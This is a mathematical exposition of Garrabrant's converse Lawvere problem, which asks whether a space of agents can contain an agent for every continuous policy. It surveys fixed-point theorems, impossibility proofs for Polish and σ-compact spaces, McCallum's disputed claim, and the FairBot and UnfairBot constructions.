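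Suppose an agent observes x and wants to know which program produced it. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies each program's initial probability by a weight and divides by the total. The weight is 1 if the program runs forever. If the program halts, the weight is 4/3 when the bit of x at the step where it halts is 0, and 2/3 when that bit is 1. In base 5, the digits of 15/4 times the total are 3 for each program that runs forever and 4 or 2 for each one that halts. Anyone who can compute the conditional probabilities can therefore work out the total and solve the halting problem. Ackerman, Freer and Roy also smooth the construction so that the conditional distribution is continuous at every observation but still uncomputable.

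This is the same kind of failure as Mennen's constant policy with an uncomputable value. A halting oracle would make the calculation possible, but no oracle helps with the fractions.

Noise can remove both obstacles. Let U and E be random real numbers and V a random point of an effective Polish space, all of which a program can generate with probability one. If E is independent of U and V and has a bounded, computable density, then the conditional distribution of U and V given the noisy reading U + E is computable. Bayes' rule weights each possible value u of U by the noise density at the reading minus u. Because this density is bounded and computable, a program can average over all values of u to any accuracy. In the coin example, noise blurs the distinction between fractions and irrational numbers. In the halting example, it obscures the later bits of x, so programs that halt late hardly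 matter.

An agent with noisy sensors needs only this computable answer. But the agent can't use it to recover the noiseless answer, because no program can work out how little noise is enough for a given accuracy. Reading more bits of x has the same limitation. After reading k exact bits, an agent can compute the right probabilities given those bits by running each program for k steps and ignoring programs too unlikely to matter. As k grows, these probabilities approach the uncomputable ones, but no program can tell in general how close they are.

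## Why does diagonalisation not settle whether agents can have every continuous policy?

Continuity prevents an agent from making sharp decisions, but it also rules out the crude contrarian, whose policy contradicts itself. Garrabrant notes that people new to the converse Lawvere problem often still expect it to have no solution, either because of a diagonal argument or because there seem to be too many policies. William Lawvere's 1969 fixed-point theorem shows why the diagonal argument fails. The argument needs a function that maps every value to a different one, and no continuous function from [0,1] to itself does this.

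### Lawvere's theorem and Cantor's

A fixed point of a function r from a set Y to itself is a value p for which r(p) = p. Suppose that agents' policies take values in Y and that every permitted policy is the fibre f(u, ·) of some agent u. Suppose also that one permitted policy is to apply r to whatever the opponent b does when it meets its own copy. Then r has a fixed point, by Lawvere's theorem.

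Some agent u carries out the policy just described, so f(u, b) = r(f(b, b)) for every b. When u meets a copy of itself, this becomes f(u, u) = r(f(u, u)), so f(u, u) is a fixed point of r.

Cantor's theorem states that no function q maps a set A onto the collection of all subsets of A. It follows if we choose an r that has no fixed point. Suppose such a q existed, and let f(a, b) be 1 if b belongs to q(a) and 0 otherwise. Every function from A to {0,1} picks out a subset of A, so it would be a fibre of f. By Lawvere's theorem, every function from {0,1} to itself would then have a fixed point, but the function that swaps 0 and 1 has none. Roberts (2021), in *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument*, notes that Cantor used the letters m and w instead of digits, and a function that exchanges them.

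If every function counts as a policy, diagonalisation shows that a space can contain an agent for every policy only if Y has a single value. This is because any Y with two different values v and w has a function with no fixed point. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* constructs one by sending v to w and everything else to v. For Y = [0,1], with v = 0 and w = 1, the function sends 0 to 1 and every other number to 0. It is discontinuous at 0, so requiring continuity excludes it.

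The survey also points out that the proof uses only the one agent u. A space can therefore lack nearly every policy without the diagonal argument showing that any is missing. For example, a space might contain a single agent, which cooperates with its own copy with probability 1/2. This agent carries out the contrarian policy of cooperating with probability 1 − f(b, b), but no agent in the space cooperates with probability 0.3.

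### The circle test

If f and r are continuous, then r(f(b, b)) varies continuously with b. A space can therefore have an agent for every continuous policy with values in Y only if every continuous function from Y to itself has a fixed point.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that closed balls of every finite dimension have this property. For the interval [0,1], which is a one-dimensional ball, the theorem is the earlier observation that the graph of r must meet the line r(p) = p. The same is true with more than two actions. With three, for example, a policy's values are triples of probabilities that add up to 1. These triples form a triangle, which we can deform continuously into a disc, so Brouwer's theorem applies again.

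The diagonal argument works for some other sets of values. Suppose each agent chooses a compass direction instead of a probability, so Y is a circle. Turning every direction by 90 degrees is continuous and has no fixed point, so no space contains an agent for every continuous policy of this kind. Garrabrant recommends this as a quick check on any proposed solution. If a construction would also work with the circle in place of [0,1], it must contain a mistake.

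The check is demanding because a short piece of a circle looks exactly like a short piece of an interval. The endpoints also matter. If agents always leave some chance of either action, probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. The function r(p) = (1 + p)/2 moves every such probability halfway towards 1, and its only fixed point is 1, which is excluded. A model in which agents can come arbitrarily close to certainty but never reach it therefore has no agent for some continuous policies.

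The circle test applies only if agents must match policies exactly. *Lawvere's fixed point theorem*, an entry in nLab, an online reference on category theory, gives an example with countably many agents, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. We can let their policies be all the sequences that start with finitely many directions, each a rational number of degrees, and then point north forever. For any policy, margin of error and number n, some agent stays within that margin of the policy against the first n opponents. This includes the policy of turning f(b, b) by 90 degrees. Any agent that closely approximates this policy against the first n opponents has a number above n, so its own copy is not among those opponents.

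Counting agents and policies does not settle the question either. A continuous policy on [0,1] is determined by its values at the rational numbers, so there are no more such policies than numbers in [0,1], and we can give each policy its own number. But the agents are also the observations. A commenter on Garrabrant's post considers a set of numbers that encode all the continuous policies on [0,1]. If these numbers are the agents, the agents observe only each other, and the set leaves out some numbers in [0,1]. A policy may now jump at a missing number and still be continuous, so there can be new policies that no agent carries out. The commenter hoped that some larger set would have an agent for every continuous policy, since adding agents also removes gaps at which policies can jump.

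### Brouwer's theorem as a by-product

If agents could have every continuous policy, this would give a new proof of Brouwer's theorem in one dimension. For any continuous r from [0,1] to itself, some agent u would cooperate with each agent b with probability r(f(b, b)), where f(b, b) is the probability that b cooperates with its own copy. Taking b = u shows that f(u, u) would be a fixed point of r.

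Garrabrant's second reason for interest in the problem is that a solution would connect two families of results that mathematicians usually prove by quite different means. Lawvere's theorem underlies Gödel's incompleteness theorem and Löb's theorem, and so also the agents that cooperate by finding proofs about each other. Brouwer's theorem and related theorems show that Nash equilibria and reflective oracles exist. Roberts found a version of Lawvere's theorem with much weaker assumptions, but explicitly does not claim to unify the two families.

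McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, attempts the derivation by giving one set of agents two topologies, one for when agents act and another, with fewer open sets, for when other agents observe them. (McCallum also argues that no space with a single topology can be a solution if [0,1]^X exists.) Having two topologies makes it much easier to find a continuous policy map onto all the policies. For example, if every set of acting agents is open, any policy map is continuous. But the proof of Lawvere's theorem also requires f(b, b) to vary continuously with b as an observed agent. McCallum guarantees this by imposing a condition that, according to the survey, does not follow from having a continuous surjection.

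The agents in McCallum's construction cannot meet this condition. They are bit strings of uncountable length, and as observations they form a compact space in which a continuous yes-or-no test can separate any two disjoint closed sets. If f(b, b) varied continuously, such a test could separate the agents for which it is at most 1/3 from those for which it is at least 2/3. The policy of always cooperating on the side with the low values and always defecting on the other side would then be continuous, so some agent u would have to carry it out. This is a contradiction, because if f(u, u) were 1, u would be on the side where the policy defects, and if f(u, u) were 0, u would be on the side where it cooperates. The policy is a continuous version of the crude contrarian, and the construction does not prove Brouwer's theorem.

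Bauer and Hanson do derive Brouwer's theorem from Lawvere's, but inside a topos, a self-contained world of sets and functions with its own logic. They build this topos from the sequence that Joseph Miller constructed to resist diagonalisation. In it, a function g from the whole numbers to [0,1] exists only if a program can compute it from Miller's sequence, and the program must give the same result whichever names of the terms it reads.

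The whole numbers can then serve as agents for all these functions. Suppose that program m computes g. From m and n, we can work out the number ℓ(m, n) of a program that computes g(n). Miller arranged the sequence so that if program i computes a number in [0,1] in this name-independent way, that number is term i of the sequence. Hence g(n) is term ℓ(m, n). If we define f(m, n) as this term for all m and n, every g is a fibre of f. By Lawvere's theorem, every function from [0,1] to itself in the topos then has a fixed point. The same holds for squares, cubes and so on, because one sequence can store several by alternating between their terms.

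The construction also passes the circle test. Rotations still have no fixed points in the topos, so no such list of sequences of directions exists there. However, the construction does not answer Garrabrant's question, because the objects of the topos are not topological spaces. The law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false, also does not hold in the topos. Bauer and Hanson prove that no function on the real numbers in the topos has a jump, but they could not determine whether all such functions are continuous.

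### Similar policies, dissimilar agents

Garrabrant originally asked for a homeomorphism between X and [0,1]^X, which would give each policy exactly one agent, and that agent would vary continuously with the policy. Eisenstat used Lawvere's theorem to show that such a homeomorphism would allow the construction of something impossible, so none exists.

For each continuous r from [0,1] to itself, let u_r be the agent whose policy sends each agent b to r(f(b, b)). A small change in r changes this policy only slightly, so if the map from agents to policies is a homeomorphism, it also changes u_r only slightly. The probability f(u_r, u_r) therefore varies continuously with r. By Lawvere's theorem, this probability is a fixed point of r, so it gives a continuous choice of fixed point for every r.

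No such choice exists, even though every r has a fixed point. Szymik (2012), in *Homotopies and the universal fixed point property*, gives a family of functions that shows why. Scaled to the interval [0,1], with t between 0 and 2/3, it is:

- r_t(p) = 1/3 if p is at most t
- r_t(p) = p − t + 1/3 if p is between t and t + 1/3
- r_t(p) = 2/3 if p is at least t + 1/3.

The graph of r_t is a ramp between two flat pieces, and increasing t slides it to the right. If t is below 1/3, the ramp lies above the line r(p) = p, and the only fixed point is 2/3. If t is above 1/3, the ramp lies below the line, and the only fixed point is 1/3. At t = 1/3, the ramp lies on the line, and every number from 1/3 to 2/3 is a fixed point. For t = 0.33 and t = 0.34, the two functions differ by at most 0.01, but their fixed points are 1/3 apart. Any choice of fixed points must therefore jump as t passes 1/3. Szymik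 proves that the same problem arises for every convex set with more than one point in a finite-dimensional space, so giving the agents more actions does not avoid it.

Eisenstat's argument works whenever we can choose an agent for each policy so that the choice varies continuously with the policy, even if several agents have the same policy. The survey proves a general result of this kind about an object D that maps onto its own function space D^D. If some permitted map selects a representative in D for each function, then another permitted map selects a fixed point for each function.

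In any solution to Garrabrant's problem, similar policies sometimes require dissimilar agents. An agent that carries out the policy r_t(f(b, b)) must cooperate with its own copy with probability 2/3 if t is just below 1/3, and with probability 1/3 if t is just above. Since f(b, b) is continuous, these agents cannot approach a common agent as t approaches 1/3 from the two sides, although their policies approach the same policy. So no continuous procedure can turn descriptions of policies into agents.

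Letting a machine's result depend on the name it reads does not help it find fixed points, for the same reason it does not help with the sign test. Suppose a machine reads a suitable name of r_t for t = 1/3 and outputs a number meant to be within 0.1 of a fixed point. That number is too far from at least one of 1/3 and 2/3, so it is wrong for some t slightly above or below 1/3 whose function has a name that begins with the entries the machine read.

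### FairBot and UnfairBot

Some interesting agents have policies that refer to the agents themselves. For example, FairBot cooperates with each opponent with the same probability that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. We cannot write down its policy until we know which agent FairBot is. An ordinary solution guarantees only that some agent treats each opponent as that opponent treats another, fixed agent.

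Garrabrant therefore poses a stronger problem. A continuous function F from X to a space Z is ubiquitous if every continuous function G from X to Z agrees with F at some point of X. A ubiquitous function is surjective, because it must agree somewhere with each constant function. The stronger problem is to find a space X with a ubiquitous policy map from X to [0,1]^X.

Even an ordinary solution would give a simpler ubiquitous function, the map from X to [0,1] that sends b to f(b, b). Any continuous policy g belongs to some agent u, so g(u) = f(u, u). The stronger problem requires entire policies to agree, not just single probabilities.

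To obtain FairBot, let G send each agent b to the policy g_b(a) = f(a, b), which treats each opponent a the way a treats b. This policy varies continuously with b. If the policy map is ubiquitous, some agent b has g_b as its own policy, so f(b, a) = f(a, b) for every a, and b is FairBot. The same reasoning works for any policy that depends continuously on the agent carrying it out. Similarly, for any computable transformation of programs, some program behaves exactly like its transformed version. This is Kleene's recursion theorem, which the survey proves.

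FairBot gives its opponents a strong incentive to cooperate. In Garrabrant's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player's payoff is twice the opponent's probability of cooperating minus the player's own. FairBot cooperates with the same probability p as its opponent, so each receives 2p − p = p. The opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns both players 1.

The outcome is less certain when FairBot plays another copy of itself. FairBot's defining condition then requires only that f(b, b) equal itself, which is true of any probability. The two copies may fully cooperate or both defect, and the definition of a ubiquitous map doesn't determine which. Critch and colleagues' proof-searching agents do cooperate, under the conditions described earlier.

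UnfairBot does the opposite of FairBot. If its opponent cooperates with probability p, UnfairBot cooperates with probability 1 − p. We obtain it from a ubiquitous policy map by replacing the policy f(a, b) with 1 − f(a, b). Its opponent receives 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p, and so does best by always defecting.

Suppose FairBot meets UnfairBot. Let p be the probability that FairBot cooperates and q the probability that UnfairBot cooperates. FairBot's rule requires p = q, and UnfairBot's requires q = 1 − p. Together they give p = 1 − p, so both probabilities are 1/2, and each player has an expected payoff of 1/2. UnfairBot also cooperates with its own copy with probability 1/2, for the same reason.

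Without randomising, FairBot and UnfairBot would be in the same position as two deterministic players of Matching Pennies who can predict each other. Garrabrant notes that the two agents would produce a paradox in earlier models in which agents with yes-or-no actions prove theorems about each other. With probabilities, the paradox disappears because p ↦ 1 − p has a fixed point in [0,1]. This does not prove that the two agents exist, since FairBot and UnfairBot both depend on a ubiquitous policy map that may not exist. (Reflective oracles provide a true FairBot by other means.)

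### When there is no suitable function space

Lawvere originally stated the theorem for cartesian closed categories. A category consists of objects and permitted maps between them, such as topological spaces and continuous functions. It is cartesian closed if it has products, such as the space of pairs of agents, and a suitable function space for any two objects. Topological spaces do not always have suitable function spaces, so according to the survey, anyone who applies the theorem to them must specify the spaces, the topology on the policies and the sense in which agents represent every policy.

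Suppose we give the policies the compact-open topology. Szymik recalls that the probability g(b) then depends continuously on the policy g and the opponent b together if X is, for example, a locally compact metric space. This can fail for other spaces. A policy map could then be continuous even though f(b, b) jumped as b varied, and the policy r(f(b, b)) might not be continuous even if r is. Lawvere's proof would no longer apply, so we could not use the circle test to detect a faulty construction.

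The two-place version of the problem avoids this gap. As nLab notes, the theorem needs only products if we state it for a function on pairs. If f(a, b) is continuous on pairs of agents, then f(b, b) is continuous in b, whether or not the policies have a suitable topology. The stronger problem also has a two-place version, which asks that for every continuous function g(b, a), some agent b satisfy f(b, a) = g(b, a) for all a. Taking g(b, a) = f(a, b) gives FairBot directly. The main point of Eisenstat's argument doesn't need a function space either. As t increases from 0 to 2/3, the policies r_t(f(b, b)) change continuously, but no continuous path of agents can implement them in turn.

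## For which agent spaces is a complete set of continuous policies proved impossible?

No Polish space can contain an agent for every continuous policy towards the agents in that space, and neither can any space that is a union of countably many compact sets. Some of the proofs are diagonal arguments, while others show that the agents respond too coarsely or are too few. Whether any topological space can contain such a set of agents appears to be an open question, although a 2020 preprint claims that none can.

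The earliest of these results are by Simmons, in the discussion under Garrabrant's post. Simmons worked out the proofs over several comments, correcting errors along the way, and Mennen then collected the results as three theorems about a function f(agent, opponent) with values in [0,1]:

- No metric space X has a uniformly continuous f whose fibres include every uniformly continuous function from X to [0,1].
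- The same holds if we replace "uniformly continuous" in both places by "uniformly continuous on bounded sets".
- No locally compact Polish space X has a continuous f whose fibres include every continuous function from X to [0,1].

### A policy that needs finer input than any agent uses

If f is uniformly continuous, all the agents share one limit on how much their responses can differ between nearby opponents. Suppose that agents are numbers between 0 and 1, and that an agent's probability of cooperating changes by at most 100 times the change in the opponent. Cooperating with opponent b with probability √b is a uniformly continuous policy, but no agent follows it, because between b = 0 and b = 0.000001 that probability rises by 0.001, while an agent's changes by at most 0.0001.

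Simmons's proof constructs a policy of this kind on almost any metric space. The exceptions are spaces where any two different agents are at least some fixed positive distance apart. Every function on such a space is uniformly continuous, including the crude contrarian's policy, which no agent can follow.

Every other metric space contains pairs of different agents that are arbitrarily close together. The missing policy changes steeply between the two agents in infinitely many of these pairs.

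1. Choose pairs xₖ, yₖ for k = 1, 2, 3, … and let rₖ be the distance between xₖ and yₖ. Since f is uniformly continuous, we can make rₖ so small that every agent's responses to xₖ and yₖ differ by less than 2^(−k). Also make each rₖ at most a sixth of the one before.
2. Take a pair k and a later pair m. The later pair is too tight to have one member within rₖ/3 of xₖ and one member within rₖ/3 of yₖ, since rₖ would then be less than rₖ/3 + rₖ/6 + rₖ/3. So xₖ or yₖ is at least rₖ/3 away from both members of pair m. One of the two has this property for infinitely many m. Call it xₖ, swapping the names if necessary, and drop the later pairs for which it fails. Do this for each remaining pair in turn.
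3. No agent can be within rₖ/6 of xₖ for two different values of k, because xₖ is now at least rₖ/3 away from every later xₘ. Each y is therefore that close to the x of at most one later pair, and we can drop that pair too. After renumbering, xₖ is at least rₖ/6 away from every y on the list, including its own partner.
4. Let D(z) be the distance from agent z to the set of all the y's, meaning the greatest lower bound of the individual distances. Then D(yₖ) = 0, and D(xₖ) is at least rₖ/6.
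5. Let j be the function with j(0) = 0 whose graph joins the points (rₖ/6, 2^(1−k)) by straight lines and stays at 1 beyond r₁/6. The missing policy is g(z) = j(D(z)).

The policy g is uniformly continuous, because j is and because D never changes by more than the distance between two agents. Its values at xₖ and yₖ differ by at least 2^(1−k), whereas every agent's responses to them differ by less than 2^(−k). Hence no agent follows g. (Mennen's summary defines g as the greatest lower bound of the distances themselves, leaving out j. This must be a slip, because the rest of the proof uses j, and without it g need not be steeper than f.)

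Outside the exceptional spaces, the proof does not use the fact that the opponents are themselves agents, so it would work just as well if the agents observed something else, such as the weather. The agents' shared limit on precision excludes g, which is why Simmons described the theorem in terms of an agent's limited resources for distinguishing inputs. The theorem also answers Garrabrant's original question for compact metric spaces such as [0,1], where every continuous f is uniformly continuous.

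### Bounded sets and locally compact spaces

If f only has to be uniformly continuous on bounded sets, agents far from a chosen origin may be more sensitive to small differences between agents than those near it. The same construction works if some bounded set B contains pairs of different agents as close together as we like. We choose each pair (xₖ, yₖ) from B, close enough together that every agent within distance k of the origin has responses to xₖ and yₖ that differ by less than 2^(−k). Each agent is within distance k of the origin for all large enough k, so it does not follow g. If no bounded set contains such pairs, every function is uniformly continuous on bounded sets, and the crude contrarian is again the missing policy.

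Mennen's summary of this proof has a small gap. Mennen chooses the pairs by considering only the agents in B, so the policy g might belong to an agent outside B. Simmons's version avoids this by using larger and larger balls of agents, as above.

The theorem about bounded sets is mainly a step towards the one about locally compact Polish spaces. Every such space has a metric that gives the same open sets and makes every closed bounded set compact. Continuous functions are then uniformly continuous on bounded sets, so the earlier theorem applies. On the interval (0, 1], for example, the distance |x − y| + |1/x − 1/y| works because no bounded set can come arbitrarily close to 0.

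In general, we need a continuous "height" h such that, for every N, the points of height at most N form a compact set. We then add |h(x) − h(y)| to the distance between x and y. Simmons first based the height at x on the reciprocal of the radius up to which closed balls around x are compact. Mennen found a counterexample, an infinite set in which all distinct points are at distance 1 from each other. Every point there has the same height, so adding the height difference changes no distances, and the space is still bounded but not compact.

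The corrected height uses a dense sequence x₁, x₂, x₃, …. Let ρₙ be the supremum of the radii r for which the closed ball of radius r around xₙ is compact. If some ρₙ is infinite, closed bounded sets are already compact. Otherwise, the height of y is the smallest value of n + ρₙ/(ρₙ − d(xₙ, y)) over all n with d(xₙ, y) < ρₙ. If the height is at most N, then y lies within (1 − 1/N)ρₙ of xₙ for some n ≤ N. So finitely many compact balls contain all points of height at most N.

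### Too few agents for the policies

Stuart Armstrong hoped for a while that the real line without the whole numbers would solve the problem. In 2019 Armstrong instead proved a theorem that excludes it, along with many other spaces. The theorem applies to spaces with three properties:

- They are Hausdorff, which means that any two points lie in open sets that do not overlap.
- They are σ-compact, which means that they are unions of countably many compact sets.
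- They are Fréchet–Urysohn, which means that if every open set around a point x contains a member of some set S, then a sequence in S converges to x.

All metric spaces are Hausdorff and Fréchet–Urysohn, so σ-compactness is the only condition left to check for them. A locally compact Polish space is σ-compact, because the compact sets of points with height at most 1, 2, 3 and so on cover it. Armstrong's theorem therefore includes Simmons's third theorem. It also applies to spaces that are not locally compact, such as the rational numbers, which are a union of countably many single points.

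The proof is easiest to follow for a metric space X. If no sequence of agents converges to an agent outside the sequence, every function on X is continuous, and the crude contrarian is the missing policy. Otherwise, some sequence of distinct agents y₁, y₂, y₃, … converges to another agent y, and we only need to consider how agents treat these opponents. A continuous policy gives probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃, … for the sequence that converge to the probability p for y. Because y and the agents in the sequence form a closed set, the Tietze extension theorem extends any such convergent sequence of probabilities to a continuous policy on all of X. So if X has an agent for every continuous policy, every convergent sequence of probabilities must come from some agent.

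Let the distance between two such sequences be the largest gap between corresponding terms, and let K be one of the compact sets that make up X. A continuous map sends compact sets to compact sets, so the agents in K give a compact set of sequences. But no compact set of sequences contains a whole ball, for the same reason as with policies on [0,1]. Take a ball of radius ε around some sequence, with ε at most 1. Changing a single term of that sequence by ε/2, up or down as needed, gives another sequence in the ball. Doing this separately for each term gives infinitely many sequences that are ε/2 apart from one another.

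The compact sets can be numbered K₁, K₂, K₃, …. Any ball of sequences contains a smaller ball in which no sequence comes from an agent in K₁. That ball contains a still smaller one in which no sequence comes from an agent in K₂ either, and so on. If the radii shrink to 0, the balls close in on a single sequence, which comes from no agent in X. This is the argument behind the Baire category theorem. In effect, finitely many agents can represent all the agents in a compact set to any given accuracy, but finitely many policies cannot do the same for all the policies in a ball.

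For spaces without a metric, Armstrong uses the assumed surjection to find a suitable convergent sequence and to extend policies from it. But we do not need convergent sequences, so we can drop the Fréchet–Urysohn condition. Suppose X is σ-compact and Tychonoff. A Tychonoff space is Hausdorff, and for any closed set and any point outside it, some continuous function separates the two.

- If one of the compact sets is infinite, we can use its members as the opponents. Continuous functions on it extend to X, and it contains infinitely many non-overlapping regions, open relative to it, on which we can change a policy one at a time. The rest of the proof is the same.
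- If all the compact sets are finite, X has only countably many agents, but there are uncountably many constant policies.

Other σ-compact spaces reduce to this case if we merge agents that every continuous policy treats alike, so no σ-compact space has an agent for every continuous policy.

This remains true for Tychonoff spaces even if we require less of the policy map. *On properties close to Polish cofinality in spaces of Baire-one and continuous* (2026) shows that if the space of policies is σ-compact in the topology of pointwise convergence, every countable set of agents is closed. In this topology, policies fₙ converge to f if fₙ(b) converges to f(b) for each opponent b separately. An infinite compact set always has a countable subset that is not closed, so again X can contain only countably many agents.

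### Agents that are strings

Baire space consists of all infinite sequences of natural numbers, with two sequences close if they share a long initial segment. It is not σ-compact. In a compact set of sequences, the entries at each position are bounded. Given countably many compact sets, we can therefore choose a sequence whose nth entry, for every n, exceeds the bound on nth entries in the nth set. This sequence belongs to none of the sets, so the sets do not cover the space.

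A diagonal argument works for Baire space. Suppose f is continuous on pairs of agents in this space. A machine with a suitable oracle can read an agent x and approximate f(x, x), the probability that x cooperates with its own copy, to within 1/6. Let g(x) be 1 if the approximation is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Then g(x) is 1 only if f(x, x) is below 2/3, and 0 only if f(x, x) is above 1/3.

This is an overlapping test, but here its answer g(x) depends only on the agent x, because x is a sequence of natural numbers and the machine can always read x as its own name. The function g is continuous because the machine answers after reading finitely many entries of x. The test therefore divides Baire space into two sets, each both open and closed, with f(x, x) below 2/3 on one and above 1/3 on the other.

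If some agent u followed g, then f(u, u) would equal g(u). If this shared value were 1, it would also have to be below 2/3, and if it were 0, it would also have to be above 1/3. Both are impossible, so no agent follows g.

The same proof works for infinite bit strings. It still works if only the computable policies are required, because g is computable whenever f is. The fixed points that block the usual diagonal argument do not block this one, because no continuous path joins one string to another, so a continuous policy towards strings can jump from 1 to 0 between two opponents. A model therefore cannot have an agent for every continuous policy if it identifies each agent with a single infinite stream of symbols and takes agents to be near each other when their streams share a long beginning.

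### All Polish spaces

Simmons's third theorem does not settle the case of Polish spaces that are not locally compact, such as infinite-dimensional Hilbert space. Mennen noted that the version of the problem with f(agent, opponent) still makes sense for these spaces. Combining the argument for strings with Armstrong's theorem rules them out. Neither Simmons nor Armstrong states this result, but it follows from standard theorems.

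Suppose that X is a Polish space and that f is continuous on pairs of agents in X.

1. If X is σ-compact, Armstrong's theorem applies, since X has a metric.
2. If X is not σ-compact, a theorem of Witold Hurewicz guarantees that X has a closed subset F that is a copy of Baire space.
3. Every non-empty Polish space is the image of Baire space under some continuous function. So there is a continuous surjection p from F to X. We can think of each z in F as a label for the agent p(z), and every agent in X has at least one label.
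4. Consider f(p(z), z), the probability that the agent with label z cooperates with the opponent z. This varies continuously with z. As before, an overlapping test gives a continuous function g from F to {0,1} that is 1 only if this probability is below 2/3 and 0 only if it is above 1/3.
5. Since F is closed, the Tietze extension theorem extends g to a continuous policy on all of X.
6. Suppose that an agent a follows the extended policy, and let z be one of its labels. Then f(a, z) = g(z). If this is 1, then f(a, z) should be below 2/3, and if it is 0, then f(a, z) should be above 1/3. Both are impossible, so no agent follows the policy.

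The contrarian in this proof looks at how the agent labeled by an opponent treats that opponent, rather than how the opponent treats its own copy, and does roughly the opposite. This lets us carry out the diagonal argument inside F, even if other parts of X are connected and do not allow yes-or-no tests.

The proof also covers Garrabrant's formulation with a policy map into [0,1]^X, if the policies have the compact-open topology. Suppose agents aₙ converge to a and opponents bₙ converge to b. The set of all the bₙ together with b is compact, so the policies of the aₙ converge uniformly on it to the policy of a, and f(aₙ, bₙ) converges to f(a, b). The policy map therefore gives a continuous f on pairs, which the proof rules out.

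Mennen had pointed out that if no Polish space is a solution, then no solution is computable in the sense of effective descriptive set theory, which works with effective Polish spaces. Garrabrant notes that any solution to the stronger problem, the kind that would provide FairBot, also solves the original, so the result rules out Polish solutions to both.

The argument extends to some metric spaces that are not Polish. It needs only that X is a continuous image of Baire space and, if X is not σ-compact, that it contains a closed copy of Baire space. For metric spaces, the first condition implies the second, by a theorem of Alexander Kechris, Alain Louveau and Hugh Woodin. The argument therefore covers every Borel set of real numbers, meaning every set that we can build from intervals by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. The commenter who looked for a solution among the subsets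 of [0,1] would need one that is not Borel, which rules out almost every set of numbers that comes up in ordinary mathematics.

### McCallum's claim about every topological space

McCallum's preprint makes the much stronger claim that no topological space X for which [0,1]^X exists has a continuous surjection onto [0,1]^X. McCallum announced the result in a 2020 post, *Scott Garrabrant's problem on recovering Brouwer as a corollary of Lawvere*. The main idea is that Lawvere's proof constructs a fixed point from the policy map, but Brouwer's theorem has no constructive proof in general, so the policy map would have to contain more information about fixed points than it can.

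McCallum makes this precise with reverse mathematics, which studies which axioms a theorem needs. The basic system, RCA₀, roughly lets us form a set of whole numbers only if a program can compute it from sets we already have. It does not prove weak Kőnig's lemma, which states that every infinite tree of finite bit strings has an infinite path. Kleene's tree shows why, since no program can generate an infinite path through it. Adding the lemma to RCA₀ gives the stronger system WKL₀.

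McCallum supposes that a solution exists and uses set theory to replace it with a countable version. McCallum then chooses a model, a collection of sets of whole numbers, that contains a code for this version and satisfies RCA₀ but not weak Kőnig's lemma. A theorem cited from Stephen Simpson's textbook on reverse mathematics is used to construct, inside the model, a continuous function from [0,1] to itself that has no fixed point there. But Lawvere's proof should also work inside the model and give the function a fixed point, which would be a contradiction.

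The function that this argument needs does not exist. Shioji and Tanaka (1988), in *Fixed Point Theory in Weak Second-Order Arithmetic*, state that RCA₀ already proves that every continuous function from [0,1] to itself has a fixed point. We can see this as follows. If such a function r has a rational fixed point, there is nothing more to prove. If it does not, then r(0) is above 0 and r(1) is below 1. At the midpoint q = 1/2, r(q) differs from q, so a program can determine which is larger by approximating r(q) accurately enough. If r(q) is larger, keep the right half of the interval, and otherwise keep the left half. Repeating this gives smaller and smaller intervals that close in on a fixed point, which a program can compute from r. (This does not give one program that finds a fixed point for every r, because the program would need to know whether r has a rational fixed point.)

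Shioji and Tanaka prove that, over RCA₀, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem for the square is equivalent to weak Kőnig's lemma. In *Constructive equivalence between Brouwer's fixed-point theorem and weak König's lemma*, Kawai (2026) says that Simpson's proof uses a construction on the unit square and traces it to V. P. Orevkov's work in 1963. *Computable counter-examples to the Brouwer fixed-point theorem* (2008) presents Orevkov's example and a later one by Günter Baigger. Both are computable functions that have no fixed point with computable coordinates.

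Orevkov's construction of a computable function with no computable fixed point works on the square but not on the interval [0,1]. A tree like Kleene's gives intervals that contain every computable number between 0 and 1 but do not cover all of [0,1]. Any point of the square with computable coordinates has both coordinates in these intervals. A computable function can push all such points onto the boundary of the square without moving the points already there. Turning the boundary by a quarter of its length then leaves no computable point fixed. The boundary of [0,1] is just the points 0 and 1, so a function that pushed every computable number onto it without moving 0 or 1 would have to switch from 0 to 1 somewhere. Repeated halving would find a computable number where the function switches, and it could not be continuous there.

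Brattka and Le Roux (2012), in *Connected Choice and the Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem*, find the same division in how hard it is to compute a fixed point from a function. In one dimension, this is as hard as finding a point where a continuous function crosses zero, and in two or more dimensions it is as hard as finding a path through an infinite tree of bit strings.

McCallum's proof therefore appears to fail at this step. Replacing [0,1] with the square would make the required function available, but the argument would then apply to policies that assign two numbers between 0 and 1 to each opponent. It is not clear that a solution for one number would give a solution for two. The preprint only sketches the other steps. In the discussion under the announcement, Mennen corrected a side remark about orderings that programs can compute in polynomial time but did not discuss the function without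 a fixed point. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (second edition, October 2026) mentions McCallum's negative result but does not reproduce the proof, so it is not independent support.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no other proof that covers all topological spaces, and no example of a space that works. Such a space could not be σ-compact and, if it has a metric, could not be a continuous image of Baire space. These restrictions do not rule out many of the qcb-spaces that have no metric.

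## How much larger than its inputs must an agent be?

If all agents in a space share a limit on precision, some uniformly continuous policy needs more precision than they have. Simmons therefore asked, in the discussion under Garrabrant's post, what happens if we fix a modulus of continuity in advance and want agents only for the policies that satisfy it. Many spaces, including the infinite bit strings, contain such a set of agents. But specifying an agent in such a set can take exponentially more bits than the agent reads of its opponent.

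### Why a fixed modulus helps

Take a compact metric space of agents, and allow only policies that never magnify differences. The probability of cooperating may then change by at most the distance between two opponents. (Mathematicians call such functions 1-Lipschitz.)

We can describe one of these policies roughly by choosing finitely many opponents, so that every opponent is within 0.01 of a chosen one, and recording the policy's probability for each chosen opponent to the nearest 0.01. Two policies with the same record differ by at most 0.03 everywhere. There are finitely many possible records, so finitely many policies approximate all the others to within 0.03, and finer records give any accuracy we want. A limit of 1-Lipschitz policies is also 1-Lipschitz, so the policies form a compact space. This is a case of the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, which holds for any fixed modulus. Without a fixed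 modulus, the argument fails because a policy can have a bump so narrow that it misses every chosen opponent.

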